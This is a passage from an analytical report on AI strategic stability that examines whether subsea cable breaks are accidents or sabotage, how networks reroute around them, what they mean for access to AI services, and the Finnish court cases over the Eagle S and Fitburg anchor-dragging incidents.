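
### Resilience as an alternative

Mazarr would replace mutual threats with a "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would try to keep up with the other and make its own infrastructure hard to disable. He argues that MAIM treats the ability to strike first as stabilizing, when the Cold War showed the opposite. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first, in a strategy that aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it.

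Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance gives one side complete dominance. He accepts that a clear threshold could change how leaders behave. Promises of restraint would then be hard to trust, and the fears that MAIM is designed to manage would return.

Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque, heavily hardened race would invite panic. Mueller agrees that a state cannot make itself both as safe as possible from attack and vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals, but he points out that most protective measures add little offensive power. His point is convincing for spare capacity and faster repairs, which a rival can see and has little reason to fear. It is less convincing for hidden data centers, which Mazarr's plan would also allow, because they would worsen the problem of imagined progress that Arnold describes.

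Mueller unreservedly favors better methods of attribution. They would make deniable sabotage riskier for the state that orders it, and they could stop a government from retaliating for an accident.

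## The case that most cable breaks are accidents and networks absorb them

Ships' anchors and fishing gear break a subsea cable every two or three days worldwide, usually without anyone outside the industry noticing. Skeptics in the sabotage debate therefore argue that governments should expect a broken cable to be an accident. They add that a saboteur would achieve little by cutting one, because the traffic would take another route. If they are right, cables give a state very little leverage over a rival's AI, though power stations and data centers might still do so.

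### How often cables break

The usual figures are 150 to 200 cable faults a year, with 70 to 80% caused by human accidents, mainly with fishing gear and anchors, according to the International Cable Protection Committee's *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Most of the rest come from natural hazards and failed equipment. The committee is an industry body whose members include cable owners and repair companies. Its *2026 Plenary Highlights* reports that repair crews fixed 178 faults in 2025, slightly fewer than the annual average of 190. The yearly total has stayed level while the network has grown from about 1 million kilometers in 2014 to 1.7 million in 2025, so a given stretch of cable is now roughly 40% less likely to fail.

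The International Cable Protection Committee estimates that dragged anchors alone cause about 60 faults a year. The crew of a large vessel with its bridge near the stern may not notice that an anchor has dropped into deep water, though the resulting accident can look suspicious to people who have never worked on a ship. In 2008 one ship dragged its anchor for around 180 miles and damaged six cables.

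Theft, vandalism and incidents of unclear intent together make up less than 1% of the damage, or fewer than two faults a year. The committee believes nobody has verified a case of state sabotage since the Second World War, though it calls this belief anecdotal and has no data on it. Doug Madory, an analyst at the network-monitoring company Kentik, agreed in a Kentik podcast (2025) that confirmed cases are extremely rare. He had recently sat on a panel with people from the cable industry and national security, and the industry panelists thought the threat was somewhat overblown.

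These statistics can miss sabotage disguised as an accident, because the committee does not investigate causes. If a saboteur successfully imitates a careless crew, the break is counted as another anchor fault. If five of the 60 anchor faults each year were deliberate, the totals would look much the same, since they already vary by more than five from year to year. The figures are good evidence that sabotage is not a common cause of cable damage worldwide, but much weaker evidence about the cause of a particular break in a tense region.

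### What officials concluded about the Baltic

The argument has been most heated over the Baltic Sea. At least 11 subsea cables were damaged there between October 2023 and the end of 2025, according to figures from the maritime analytics firm Windward in MarineLink's *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026). Many observers suspected Russia.

The Record's *European officials increasingly certain Baltic Sea cable breaks are accidental, not sabotage* reported in March 2025 that officials from several countries on the North and Baltic Seas said their governments were increasingly confident that the Baltic breaks were accidents and that the Kremlin had not ordered them. Their evidence included investigations of specific incidents, intelligence assessments and shipping data. Sanctions have brought more ships into the Baltic, because Russia exports oil on a "shadow fleet"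 of up to 1,000 decrepit vessels with obscure owners. The officials had heard in briefings that cable faults had not risen out of proportion to the traffic. More ships in worse condition could therefore explain a cluster of breaks.

The Washington Post had reported a similar conclusion two months earlier. Data Center Dynamics' *Baltic subsea cable damage was accidental, not sabotage* summarizes that report, in which American and European officials cited intercepted communications and attributed the damage to inexperienced crews aboard poorly maintained ships. One European official said there was evidence against this conclusion.

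Outsiders cannot check much of this because the officials spoke anonymously and would not share the figures. Some maritime experts suspected that the assessments rested on wrong assumptions about seamanship, or that governments preferred an innocent explanation because they feared a conflict with Russia. A German navy captain argued that a crew should notice a dragging anchor, because pulling an anchor and chain weighing more than 100 metric tons takes considerable engine power and is loud. One of the European officials replied that some captains know the anchor is down but would rather not argue with the crew about going out to the bow in bad weather.

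The officials' view deserves weight because they had intelligence that their critics lacked. But it mainly concerns whether Russia gave an order, and a crew can be at fault without one. In August 2026 a Finnish appeals court held that most of one tanker's anchor dragging could not count as an accident (Martin, 2026, *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*).

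### How traffic gets around a break

Internet data travels in packets, small pieces that each carry a destination address. Machines called routers pass them along, and each router keeps a list of routes to every part of the network.

When a cable breaks, the equipment at each end detects the loss of light almost immediately. The routers there mark the link as dead and send neighboring routers an update on which destinations they can no longer reach through it. Each neighbor switches to its next-best route and forwards the update. Within seconds or minutes, most traffic is moving over other cables or over land. Packets that were in the cable when it broke are lost, but the sending computer resends them when it receives no acknowledgment.

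Engineers then do the slower work of moving traffic off crowded links, and their companies buy or borrow capacity on other cables. All of this depends on arrangements made before the break, because a router can only use routes its owner has access to.

### What a cut does to AI

A subsea cable break would not normally interrupt a frontier training run, even one at an overseas data center. The center could also keep serving local users, unless it relied on login or billing systems on the far side of the break.

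An overseas center needs a link to receive new models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. Even a badly congested link would delay delivery by only hours.

When a cable breaks, traffic between users and a distant model may take a longer route, but a detour of 10,000 kilometers adds only 0.1 seconds to a round trip, or about 1% to a reply that takes ten seconds to write. Opening a new secure connection takes two or three round trips, so the detour might add 0.3 seconds to the first answer. An AI agent on a user's own computer may exchange hundreds of messages with a distant model, but 300 delays of 0.1 seconds add only half a minute to what could be an hour's work. Live voice conversation is more sensitive to delay because people notice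 short pauses in speech.

Lost capacity is a more serious problem. Suppose a country has four equal cables, each 60% full. If one breaks, the other three can carry all the traffic at 80% of capacity. If two break, the other two would need to run at 120%, so about a sixth of the traffic could not get through. Routers hold the excess packets briefly and then discard them. Senders then retransmit, and connections slow down or fail. A detour adds the same fraction of a second for every user, whereas congestion gets abruptly worse once demand exceeds capacity.

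In September 2025, damage to fiber on land in Bulgaria left too little capacity between Google's Sofia site and the rest of its network. For about an hour, people in Turkey, Greece and Bulgaria had trouble using Search, Gmail and YouTube. Google had other routes available, but Hicks notes in *Diving Into the Red Sea Cable Cuts & More Outage News* that its engineers had to redirect the traffic by hand, which suggests that the automatic systems could not handle the problem.

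Text needs very little network capacity. A 1,000-word answer is about six kilobytes, roughly what a high-definition video stream uses in a hundredth of a second. A carrier that gave text priority could keep a chatbot working over a small surviving link, though routers normally discard packets regardless of their contents. Services that handle video or large collections of documents would suffer much more.

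### The Red Sea

More than a dozen cables run through the Red Sea, where the water is fairly shallow and ships often anchor while they wait to enter the Suez Canal. The Red Sea is a hard test for the skeptics because one event there can damage several cables at once.

In February 2024 Houthi militants in Yemen hit the cargo ship Rubymar. The crew abandoned it with its anchor down, and the drifting ship probably cut submarine cables in the Red Sea. Madory counts three cut cables in *What Caused the Red Sea Submarine Cable Cuts?* and describes disruption for internet providers from East Africa to Southeast Asia. The Hong Kong carrier HGC estimated that the damage affected about a quarter of the data traffic between Asia and Europe (Schuler 2024, *Telecoms Company Confirms Damage to Red Sea Submarine Cables*). The case is hard to classify as either accident or sabotage, because the attack on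 the ship was deliberate but the damage to the cables was apparently a side effect.

On September 6, 2025, four cable systems failed near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. *Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet in Asia, Middle East* (Gambrell, 2025) reported that Yemen's internationally recognized government linked the cuts to Houthi attacks. The International Cable Protection Committee's early analysis pointed instead to a commercial ship, probably dragging its anchor. Microsoft told Azure customers that it had rerouted their traffic without interruption but expected delays, in a notice quoted by PPC Land (2025). Madory's measurements showed that the other large cloud companies, which use the same cables, had also slowed down, although they had not announced it and news coverage made it look like a Microsoft problem. All of the large cloud companies, including Microsoft, stayed online.

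Rerouting worked better farther from the break. Hicks found that traffic between Amazon's cloud and European destinations took 100 to 200 milliseconds longer, with hardly any lost packets. By the arithmetic above, that equals an extra 10,000 to 20,000 kilometers of fiber each way, though congestion may account for part of the delay. By comparison, Kentik's *Cloud Observer* recorded increases of around 40 milliseconds on many routes when a single large cable between Asia and Europe was out of service. Users close to Jeddah had both delays and packet loss. So did users in Riyadh, far inland, because their international traffic normally reaches the sea through Jeddah.

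Someone in Frankfurt using a model in Mumbai would therefore have noticed little, while someone in Riyadh using a model abroad might have had requests fail. The skeptics are right about the cloud companies' long-distance networks, but their case is weaker for countries next to a break, where traffic has to fit onto fewer alternative routes.

Companies cannot always tell how many backup routes they have. Ponraj points out in *Anchors Aweigh, Networks Down* that cables that appear separate may share physical infrastructure, so one accident can disable both a main route and its backup. The industry's secrecy makes this worse, because cable operators tell their customers about faults but rarely tell the public. Madory says early coverage of the September cuts named only two of the four cables. This secrecy also makes rumors of sabotage more likely.

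### Tonga

A volcanic eruption in January 2022 broke Tonga's only international cable. The Pacific country lost almost all contact with the outside world because its routers had no comparable route to switch to. *Internet is back in Tonga after 38 days of outage* (Tomé, 2022) uses Cloudflare's traffic data to show that the country went 38 days without full internet access. Anyone there who relied on an AI model overseas would have lost it for more than five weeks, even with data centers still running elsewhere.

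Few countries depend on a single cable, but many depend on only a few. *Report of the Working Groups* (2026), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, names small island states and the least developed countries as especially vulnerable and warns that much of the world's traffic passes through a few maritime chokepoints. But the effect of any one chokepoint is easy to exaggerate. The International Cable Protection Committee says cables through the Strait of Hormuz carry less than 1% of international bandwidth and calls the risk there regional rather than global.

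The committee also says most cable damage does not disrupt service, yet 52% of the 2025 repairs in its figures are classed as "service-affecting." Both can be true if "service-affecting" covers any interruption on the cable itself, including those users never noticed because their traffic moved elsewhere. However, Cloudflare found that several cable cuts badly disrupted connections in a number of countries in the last quarter of 2025.

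### Waiting for a ship

Rerouting gives the owner time to repair a broken cable. The owner has to locate the fault, get permits and send a ship with spare cable. The crew then lifts the broken ends from the seabed and joins in a new section. In 2025 an average of 23.4 days passed between the notice of a fault and the ship's departure, and the voyage took another 7.7 days. The longest delay was 947 days.

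A few very slow repairs pull such averages up. Sofia Connect's *ITU's submarine cable resilience report puts numbers on a problem* (2026), a Bulgarian carrier's summary of the ITU findings, gives a median of eight days before repairs begin and a mean of 22.7. The median or average wait is under two days in South Africa and under four in Britain, largely because ships stand ready nearby. The same summary reports that the worldwide average rose from under 20 days in 2012 to over 50 in 2024. That rise is hard to reconcile with the lower figures, probably because they cover different years and stages of the work, but Digital Watch's *Panel 2* also reports that repair times have grown considerably while the number of faults has stayed level.

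A wait of this length can be harmless when backups are in place. The West Africa Cable System lost a segment between the two Congos on October 29, 2026, and returned to service on November 16. Congo Telecom kept its customers connected over other links in the meantime, according to Telecompaper's *WACS subsea cable completes repairs*.

However, the repair fleet is small. About 70 ships worldwide can repair cables, and only 20 to 25 of them are dedicated to the work or on long-term charter. If those ships did every repair, each would handle seven to nine a year, and some repairs would be delayed if several cables in one region broke at once. The fleet is also aging. TeleGeography's *Current State and Forecasts for Submarine Cable Maintenance* projects that about 65% of maintenance ships will reach the end of their working lives within 15 years, and owners have invested little in replacements,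 which cost $100 million to $150 million each.

Fighting can keep a repair ship away even when one is available. After the 2024 cuts in the Red Sea, cable operators spent months negotiating with both factions that control Yemen, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Damaged Internet Subsea Cables Repaired in Red Sea Amid Militant Attacks*. When the first cable came back into service, two others were still waiting for the same ship.

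The skeptics' case is therefore strongest for one or two breaks in peacetime, in a region with spare cables and a repair ship nearby. A state at war could damage many cables at once and threaten repair crews. Western officials told Reuters that Russia used submersibles in the spring of 2026 to rehearse disabling Arctic cables in a conflict with NATO. The yearly number of anchor accidents doesn't predict how many cables would fail in such a conflict. An American company could still train its models at home, but many of its overseas customers might be unable to access them.

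## What investigators found in the Baltic and around Taiwan

The officials who called the Baltic cable breaks accidents did not release their evidence, but prosecutors have to present theirs in court, where the accused can dispute it. Finnish courts have now dealt with cases involving two of the ships, the oil tanker Eagle S and the cargo ship Fitburg. On November 5, 2026, the Helsinki District Court found that the Fitburg's captain and boatswain had damaged cables intentionally.

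The two ships damaged seven cables between them. Windward counted at least 11 damaged cables in the Baltic, so more than half of the damage may have happened on two days. Counting cables therefore overstates the number of incidents, and a finding about a single voyage can considerably change the overall assessment.

### Other damage in the Baltic and around Taiwan

Windward's count starts in October 2023. The Northern Voices' *The Anchor Problem* reports damage that month to the Balticconnector gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia and to a data cable between Sweden and Estonia. The Newnew Polar Bear, a Chinese-owned container ship, dragged its anchor in the Baltic the same month. China later opened a trial over the incident, according to The Maritime Executive's *Helsinki Court Dismisses Charges in Case of Cable Damage*. The trial could establish what happened on board, but it is unlikely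 to reveal whether the Chinese government played any part, since the state bringing the prosecution would also be the suspect.

Two more data cables were damaged in November 2024, including C-Lion1, which runs from Helsinki to Rostock in Germany. Another fiber-optic cable was damaged in January 2025.

Taiwan has prosecuted the captain of a Chinese-owned cargo ship over cable damage. The Maritime Executive mentions this case alongside several unresolved cases in the Baltic and elsewhere.

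### Eagle S

On Christmas Day 2024 the Eagle S, carrying Russian oil, dragged its 11,000-kilogram anchor for about 90 kilometers across the floor of the Gulf of Finland. Prosecutors said it broke five cables, according to The Star's *Finnish court dismisses case against crew in Baltic Sea cable breach trial* (2025). Four carried internet traffic, and the fifth was Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia, which was out of service for about six months.

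Finnish authorities contacted the ship at 3:20 that afternoon. According to the appeals court's account, which Martin summarizes, the crew replied that both anchors were up and secured. The port anchor was in fact on the seabed, and the tanker dragged it for more than three hours, cutting four more cables, until armed Finnish units boarded by helicopter. The crew did not resist.

Despite the false answer, prosecutors did not accuse the officers of setting out to cut cables. Helsinki District Court's *District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S* (2025) says so explicitly. Prosecutors alleged that the captain and two other officers knew the anchor gear was in poor repair and deliberately neglected their duties. The officers said the damage was an accident. They said that engine trouble and rough weather had slowed the ship, and that nothing had indicated a fallen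 anchor.

In October 2025 the district court accepted much of this. It found that the mechanism securing the anchor had failed, and it called the loss of the anchor "an incident of navigation," as The Moscow Times (2025) reported. It then dismissed the case because it could not apply Finnish criminal law.

Investigators lacked some evidence that might have established what the crew knew. The ship's voyage data recorder, the equivalent of an aircraft's black box, was not working. The court also heard allegations that the ship's manager had told the captain to destroy communications and withhold information from investigators. Such an order would be consistent with sabotage, but a company that moves Russian oil has other reasons to keep its messages from European police.

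The appeals court overturned the dismissal in August 2026. It accepted that the anchor's initial fall could have been accidental, but held that what the crew did after the authorities contacted them could not have been. Estlink 2 had apparently broken before that contact, so the costliest damage came before the point at which the court ruled out an accident. The cable's owners, the Finnish and Estonian grid operators, are claiming about €105 million from the three officers, with €55.3 million for repairs and about €50 million for lost income.

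The ruling sent the case back to the district court for trial and did not convict anyone. The three officers had already left Finland. Either side had until October 26 to seek an appeal to the Supreme Court.

### How Finland caught the Fitburg

On December 31, 2025, the Finnish telecom company Elisa reported a fault on a cable to Estonia, and the Swedish company Arelion later reported another. The Finnish Coast Guard narrowed three possible ships down to the Fitburg within hours. It had spotted the ship crossing from Estonia's exclusive economic zone (the sea beyond territorial waters, where a coastal state has limited powers) into Finland's with its anchor down. According to The Maritime Executive's *Finland Prosecutes Captain and Bosun in Anchor Dragging Incident*, the Coast Guard ordered the ship to stop and raise the anchor, and Finnish troops then boarded it.

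The Fitburg, a 132-meter general cargo ship flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, had left St. Petersburg the day before, carrying structural steel to Israel. Its owner is a Turkish businessman with links to Russia, and its 14 crew members came from Russia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan.

Finland released the ship after about two weeks but kept the captain and three others in the country. MarineLink's *Finnish Police Suspect Four People in Subsea Cable Breach* (2026) reported in June that police had finished their investigation and had four suspects. Prosecutors charged two of them, the Russian captain Andrei Maksimenko and the Azerbaijani boatswain Vusal Majidov, who was responsible for the anchor. The trial opened on September 8.

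### The track on the seabed

The defense even disputed that the Fitburg had caused the damage. According to Perälä (2026), *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista*, a report for the Finnish news agency STT, the court found plenty of evidence that it had. A drag track on the seabed followed the ship's course and continued to the edge of Russian territorial waters. Prosecutors added that the ship had been at the damaged spots when the damage occurred, and that the type of damage was consistent with a dragging anchor.

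The anchor chain and shank (the anchor's central bar) passed over nine cables and a gas pipeline in about 130 kilometers. They damaged the two telecom cables belonging to Elisa and Arelion. The court held that the other seven cables and the pipeline had been in danger.

This evidence identifies the ship, but an accidental fall could have left the same track. The condition of the anchor gear is more informative. The court found that the ship had left St. Petersburg with its anchor raised and that the locking mechanism worked, which is the opposite of the district court's finding about the Eagle S. Prosecutors argued that an accidental fall was impossible. *Olivatko Suomenlahden kaapelivauriot vahinko, tahallinen teko vai seurausta piilevästä teknisestä viasta?* (Perälä, 2026) points out that ice covered the anchor winch and the chain stopper, so nobody could have used them for some time. An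 uncontrolled fall would also have made a lot of noise and damaged the ship, but nobody had noticed any noise or damage.

Reports of the judgment differ on how the anchor reached the water. According to Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026), an STT report published on the morning of the verdict, the court found that someone lowered it after the ship left port and before it left Russian waters. According to Perälä's report a few hours later, the court found that it "fell or was lowered" in that interval, which leaves open the possibility of an accident. The court based the convictions on what the two men did afterward, so they do not depend on which report is right.

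It is also unclear what happened to the anchor. Its flukes, the parts that dig into the seabed, were missing, and the ship was dragging only a stump. In an STT interview carried by Demokraatti, *Professori Fitburg-laivan käräjöinnistä* (2026), Kimmo Nuotio, a professor of criminal law at the University of Helsinki, said the judgment barely discussed what had happened to the rest of the anchor. He nevertheless saw somewhat clearer signs of intent than in the Eagle S case, because nothing suggested that a part had failed or that the anchor had dropped by mistake.

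### How the court inferred knowledge

Prosecutors never alleged that Maksimenko ordered anyone to lower the anchor or that Majidov helped lower it. Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Suomenlahden merikaapelivaurioista syytetyn kapteenin puolustus* (2026) reports that prosecutor Mikko Larkia explained at the start of the trial why the case could succeed without those allegations. He said the first question was whether someone lowered the anchor deliberately. If no one did, the court could still ask whether people on board noticed that they were dragging it and breaking cables. Each person's rank and duties also mattered, he said.

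The court convicted the two men for sailing on with the anchor down. The anchor was down for several hours. The crew raised it about two hours after Finnish authorities first contacted the ship, and only after the authorities had seen that it was down and told them. The court concluded that both men must have known the anchor was down as the ship crossed the cables and the pipeline. It found that Maksimenko, who was in command, had accepted that the ship would continue in that state. It also found that Majidov, the boatswain, had failed in his duty to make sure the anchor was up at sea and had actively helped keep the ship moving during those two hours.

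The inference is strongest for the period after the first contact, when the crew had been warned that something was wrong. But the Coast Guard began its search after Elisa reported a fault, so at least one cable had probably broken before anyone called the ship. For that damage, the case depends on what the men knew before the call, and the evidence is more circumstantial: a long drag, a working lock, and two people whose jobs required them to know.

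The industry's warning that a crew may not notice a dropped anchor was about large vessels, and the Fitburg is fairly small. But an anchor that has lost its flukes would presumably slow a ship less than a whole one, which makes it a little easier to believe that the crew didn't notice.

The court found purpose as well as knowledge. It classed the offense as aggravated partly because it believed the act was meant to cause society as much harm as possible, and it attributed the limited damage to chance. Prosecutors had said that Finland would have run out of gas within days if the pipeline had broken, but the size of a danger does not show that anyone intended it. A captain might knowingly sail on to keep to a schedule or, as one official suggested about other Baltic cases, to avoid an argument with the crew. None of the evidence above rules out such motives, so the finding about purpose is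 probably the easiest to challenge on appeal.

### The sentences and the appeal

Maksimenko received three and a half years in prison and Majidov two years and ten months. The offense carries two to ten years, and prosecutors had asked for at least two and a half for each man. The court also ordered the men to pay about €1.9 million together and Maksimenko to pay another €85,000, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026).

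That report, like many others in English, calls the offense aggravated sabotage. The Finnish term is *törkeä tuhotyö*, which other outlets translate as aggravated criminal mischief. Prosecutors brought the same charge against the officers of the Eagle S without accusing them of trying to cut cables. The word "sabotage" in a headline therefore does not mean that the court found a plot or a foreign sponsor. Nuotio believes the Fitburg trial was the first to apply this part of Finnish law to damaged infrastructure. Earlier cases mostly concerned arson.

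Maksimenko's lawyer said the captain would appeal, while Majidov had not decided by the day of the verdict whether to do so. The appeal could take a year. The lawyer told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that Maksimenko had not known the ship was dragging its chain, and had tried during the voyage to secure the anchor more firmly before a storm (*Осужденный капитан судна Fitburg отрицает, что действовал умышленно*, 2026). That attempt could explain why the captain thought the anchor was safely on board. But it also means that Maksimenko was paying attention to the anchor, which makes it harder to see how the captain missed that the chain was out. The Russian embassy in Helsinki called the verdict bewildering and blamed anti-Russian hysteria.

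### What the verdict does to the accident view

The European officials gave their view nine months before the Fitburg's voyage. Unless an appeals court overturns the verdict, the claim that all of the breaks were accidental no longer holds. The officials' narrower claim, that the Kremlin had not ordered the earlier breaks, is consistent with everything the Finnish courts have found.

The Fitburg damaged two cables, and the Eagle S cut four after its crew had falsely told the authorities that the anchors were secure. At least 11 cables have been damaged in the Baltic, and Finnish courts have declined to treat the breaking of these six as an accident. But the Fitburg verdict is under challenge, and the Eagle S ruling decided only where a trial could take place. If both rulings stand, bad luck explains less of the Baltic damage than the officials suggested.

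That does not mean Russia was responsible for the rest. An anchor can come loose by mistake and the crew can find out but keep sailing, which is neither an innocent accident nor an ordered attack. The appeals court described the Eagle S case in roughly these terms. Such cases may be common elsewhere too, but few cable faults caused by anchors are investigated as closely as Finland investigated these two. Closer investigation in other seas could therefore reveal many more deliberate acts but no more state sabotage.

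Several facts about the Fitburg are reasons to suspect Russia: its departure from St. Petersburg, its captain's nationality, its owner's connections and the drag track that reached Russian waters. Each also has an ordinary explanation. Every ship that leaves St. Petersburg for the open sea passes through Russian waters, and many have Russian officers. The steel on board is consistent with a normal commercial voyage, although Finnish customs suspected that it broke European Union sanctions.

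The reported findings concern the conduct of two men and include nothing about a government order. Investigators might learn more from the earliest part of the voyage, but the anchor went down in Russian waters, where Finnish police cannot investigate without Russia's cooperation. Prosecutors did not mention Russia in the Eagle S charges either.

Both cases also depended heavily on speed. Nuotio credits the Finnish authorities with learning from the Eagle S and stopping the Fitburg quickly. Much of the best evidence about what the crews knew comes from how they behaved after someone contacted them. If a ship leaves before anyone suspects it, investigators may still be able to match a seabed track to its course, but they will know much less about what the crew was thinking.

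The Fitburg verdict took ten months, even though the ship was caught in the act. The Eagle S case still had no verdict on the facts 20 months after the cables broke. A government that had to decide within days whether a break was an attack would have little more evidence than the Coast Guard had on the first afternoon: a fault report, a suspicious ship and a crew denying wrongdoing.

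## Why proving who did it is not proving who ordered it

The Fitburg verdict, if it survives the appeal, establishes that the ship's anchor gear broke two cables and that two men knowingly let it happen. It is still unclear whether a government wanted the cables broken. Attribution involves separate findings on what caused the damage, who did it, whether they meant to, and whether a state directed them.

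| Finding | Useful evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Location of the fault, condition of the broken parts, equipment logs | Who was responsible |
| Perpetrator | Ship tracks, drag marks on the seabed, access records | Whether they knew what they were doing |
| Intent | Condition of the anchor gear, reaction to a warning, messages, destroyed records | Whose idea it was |
| State direction | Orders, payments, intercepted communications, informants | How senior the official behind it was |

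Investigators can often gather their own evidence of what caused an incident and who did it, but they usually have to infer intent from conduct. Most evidence that a state directed the act is in the suspected state's phones, bank records and offices, and that state is unlikely to give foreign police access to them.

An intelligence service that intercepts an order to damage a cable may know that a state is responsible before anyone has identified the ship. American and European officials cited intercepted communications when they judged earlier cable breaks in the Baltic to be accidents. Such evidence may never be presented in court.

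Courts also use "intent" more broadly than strategists do. Under the Finnish Criminal Code, people intend a result if they aim at it or if they regard it as certain or quite probable. A captain who knows the anchor is down and expects it to hit a cable can therefore damage the cable intentionally while wanting only to reach port on time. That may be enough for a prosecutor, but a government also needs to know what the captain was trying to achieve, and for whom, to determine whether it is under attack.

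### How much proof is enough

Finnish criminal courts, like those in most countries, convict only if no reasonable doubt remains. This standard lets some guilty people go free so that courts rarely punish innocent ones. The accused can also challenge the evidence, which keeps out much of what intelligence services know, because a service that reveals an intercept in court may lose the source. The judges have to decide only whether the accused committed the crime, so they can convict a captain without considering whether anyone in Moscow gave an order.

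An intelligence service has to give its government an estimate in time to be useful, even if the evidence falls well short of proof. American agencies follow a directive that defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80% and "almost certainly" as 95 to 99%. They separately rate their confidence in a judgment, which depends on the quality of their sources. They might judge sabotage likely but have low confidence.

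Governments have no fixed standard of proof, and how probable a state's guilt must be before they act depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If there is a 20% chance that a particular state ordered the damage, acting against it makes sense only if ignoring a real attack would be more than four times as bad as acting against an innocent state. Extra naval patrols easily meet this condition because they do little harm if the suspicion is wrong, but a military strike would almost never meet it.

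Under international law, a state may respond to an unlawful act with countermeasures based on its own assessment, without waiting for a court ruling. Countermeasures are steps short of force that would otherwise be illegal. If the assessment is wrong, the state is responsible for the countermeasures it took.

The United States took a larger risk of this kind in April 1988, after a mine damaged one of its frigates in the Persian Gulf. American forces found other mines in the area with Iranian serial numbers, and within days they attacked Iranian oil platforms. Fifteen years later, the International Court of Justice called the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the American claim of self-defense.

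### Who can put a ship's crew on trial

A country can usually prosecute someone who damages a data center or a power station on its territory, but it may have no right to prosecute a foreign crew that cuts its cables at sea. The main rules are in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS).

A coastal state has fairly broad powers close to shore. Article 27 of UNCLOS lets it make arrests on a foreign ship passing through its territorial waters if a crime's consequences extend to that state. UNCLOS has no equivalent rule for the exclusive economic zone, where the Eagle S and the Fitburg damaged the cables. There, as on the high seas, Article 92 places a ship under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, the country that registered it.

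Under Article 97, only the flag state or the accused person's home country may prosecute a ship's crew after "a collision or any other incident of navigation." Article 113 requires every state to make it a crime for its ships and people to break a submarine cable deliberately or through culpable negligence. Neither article explicitly sets out what should happen when a foreign crew cuts a cable on purpose.

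Article 97 goes back to a 1926 collision on the high seas, in which the French steamer Lotus sank a Turkish ship. Turkey prosecuted a French officer, and the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1927 that it was entitled to do so. The shipping industry disliked the prospect of foreign trials after every collision, and later treaties reversed the rule.

Leaving prosecution to the flag state works only if that state cares about the damage. The Eagle S flew the flag of the Cook Islands. EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026) reports that of the three accused officers, the captain and one other were Georgian and the third was Indian. None of those three countries had lost a cable. Martin reports that Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law at Åbo Akademi University, warned after the first ruling that ships with an indifferent flag state could go on breaking cables without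 consequences.

### The first Eagle S ruling

The Helsinki District Court started from Finnish law, which treats a crime as committed in Finland if its consequences occur there. According to the court's notice, the judges thought the effects on energy and telecommunications were too small for criminal mischief, which fits the skeptics' argument that networks absorb cable damage. But the economic losses in Finland were serious enough for the alternative charge, aggravated criminal damage, so the prosecution could still continue at this point.

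The court then had to decide whether a treaty, UNCLOS, limited Finland's jurisdiction. The CMI Database, a collection of maritime rulings, summarizes the court's reasoning. Article 92 was not an obstacle because its wording covers the ship and not the people on board, but Article 97, which covers any "incident of navigation," was. UNCLOS does not define that term, but in 1956 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had given damage to submarine cables as an example in its commentary on an earlier version of the rule.

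The judges also relied on a 2020 arbitration between Italy and India, which arose after Italian marines on the tanker Enrica Lexie shot two Indian fishermen. The arbitrators said that an incident of navigation must involve the movement or maneuvering of a ship. Unlike a shooting, an anchor dragging behind a tanker meets that requirement.

The prosecutors argued that Article 97 does not apply to intentional crimes. The court answered that nothing in the wording supports that exception. It noted that legal scholars had suggested the article might not protect a crew that dragged an anchor to cut cables. But the prosecutors had accused the officers of neglecting their duties, which is much closer to the kind of mishap the article was written for.

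Article 113 gave the judges another reason to decline the case. Finland had implemented it through a law on cable damage that, outside Finnish territorial waters, applies only to Finnish ships, citizens and companies. The judges concluded that the legislature had meant to leave foreign ships to other countries.

The court therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether the officers were guilty. A Reuters report published by gCaptain, *Finnish Court Dismisses Case Against Eagle S Crew* (2025), said prosecutors had failed to prove intent, which makes the ruling sound more like an acquittal than it was.

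### The appeals court's answer

The Helsinki Court of Appeal considered the same articles in August 2026 and reached the opposite conclusion. In its view, the alleged crime took place both in the Cook Islands, because it happened on a Cook Islands ship, and in Finland, because the consequences occurred there. Both countries could therefore prosecute unless Article 97 barred Finland.

The court interpreted Article 97 in light of the Lotus case. The article was meant to protect sailors from foreign trials over collisions and similar mishaps. According to the CMI Database summary, the judges accepted that "incident" is broader than "accident," but they took it to mean an event whose consequences nobody intended because the article mentions it alongside collisions.

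On this reading, the anchor's unexpected fall and the damage it caused could count as an incident of navigation, but the later part of the voyage could not, because the crew allegedly gave a false answer to the authorities' call and did not slow down. If they had stopped then and checked the anchors, at least the last four cables would have survived.

The appeals court was not persuaded by the 1956 commentary. It also held that Article 113, which sets out what states must criminalize, does not settle which courts can hear a case. That left Finland and the Cook Islands with competing claims to jurisdiction. Under Article 59, states should resolve such conflicts fairly, considering the interests at stake, and the court favored Finland because so much of the harm had occurred there.

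The district court's reading is closer to the text and to the 1956 commentary. The appeals court's reading is closer to the purpose of the rule, and it avoids the strange result that a crew could cut a neighbor's cables on purpose and face prosecution only in a distant flag state. But that reading makes jurisdiction depend on what the crew knew, which a trial is supposed to establish. The appeals court dealt with this by relying on the alleged conduct. It is unclear whether Finland could still punish the officers if a trial showed that they believed the anchors were up.

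The legal position of the Estlink 2 cable is also uncertain. The appeals court revived its owners' claim for damages along with the charges, although the cable apparently broke during the part of the voyage when the damage could count as accidental.

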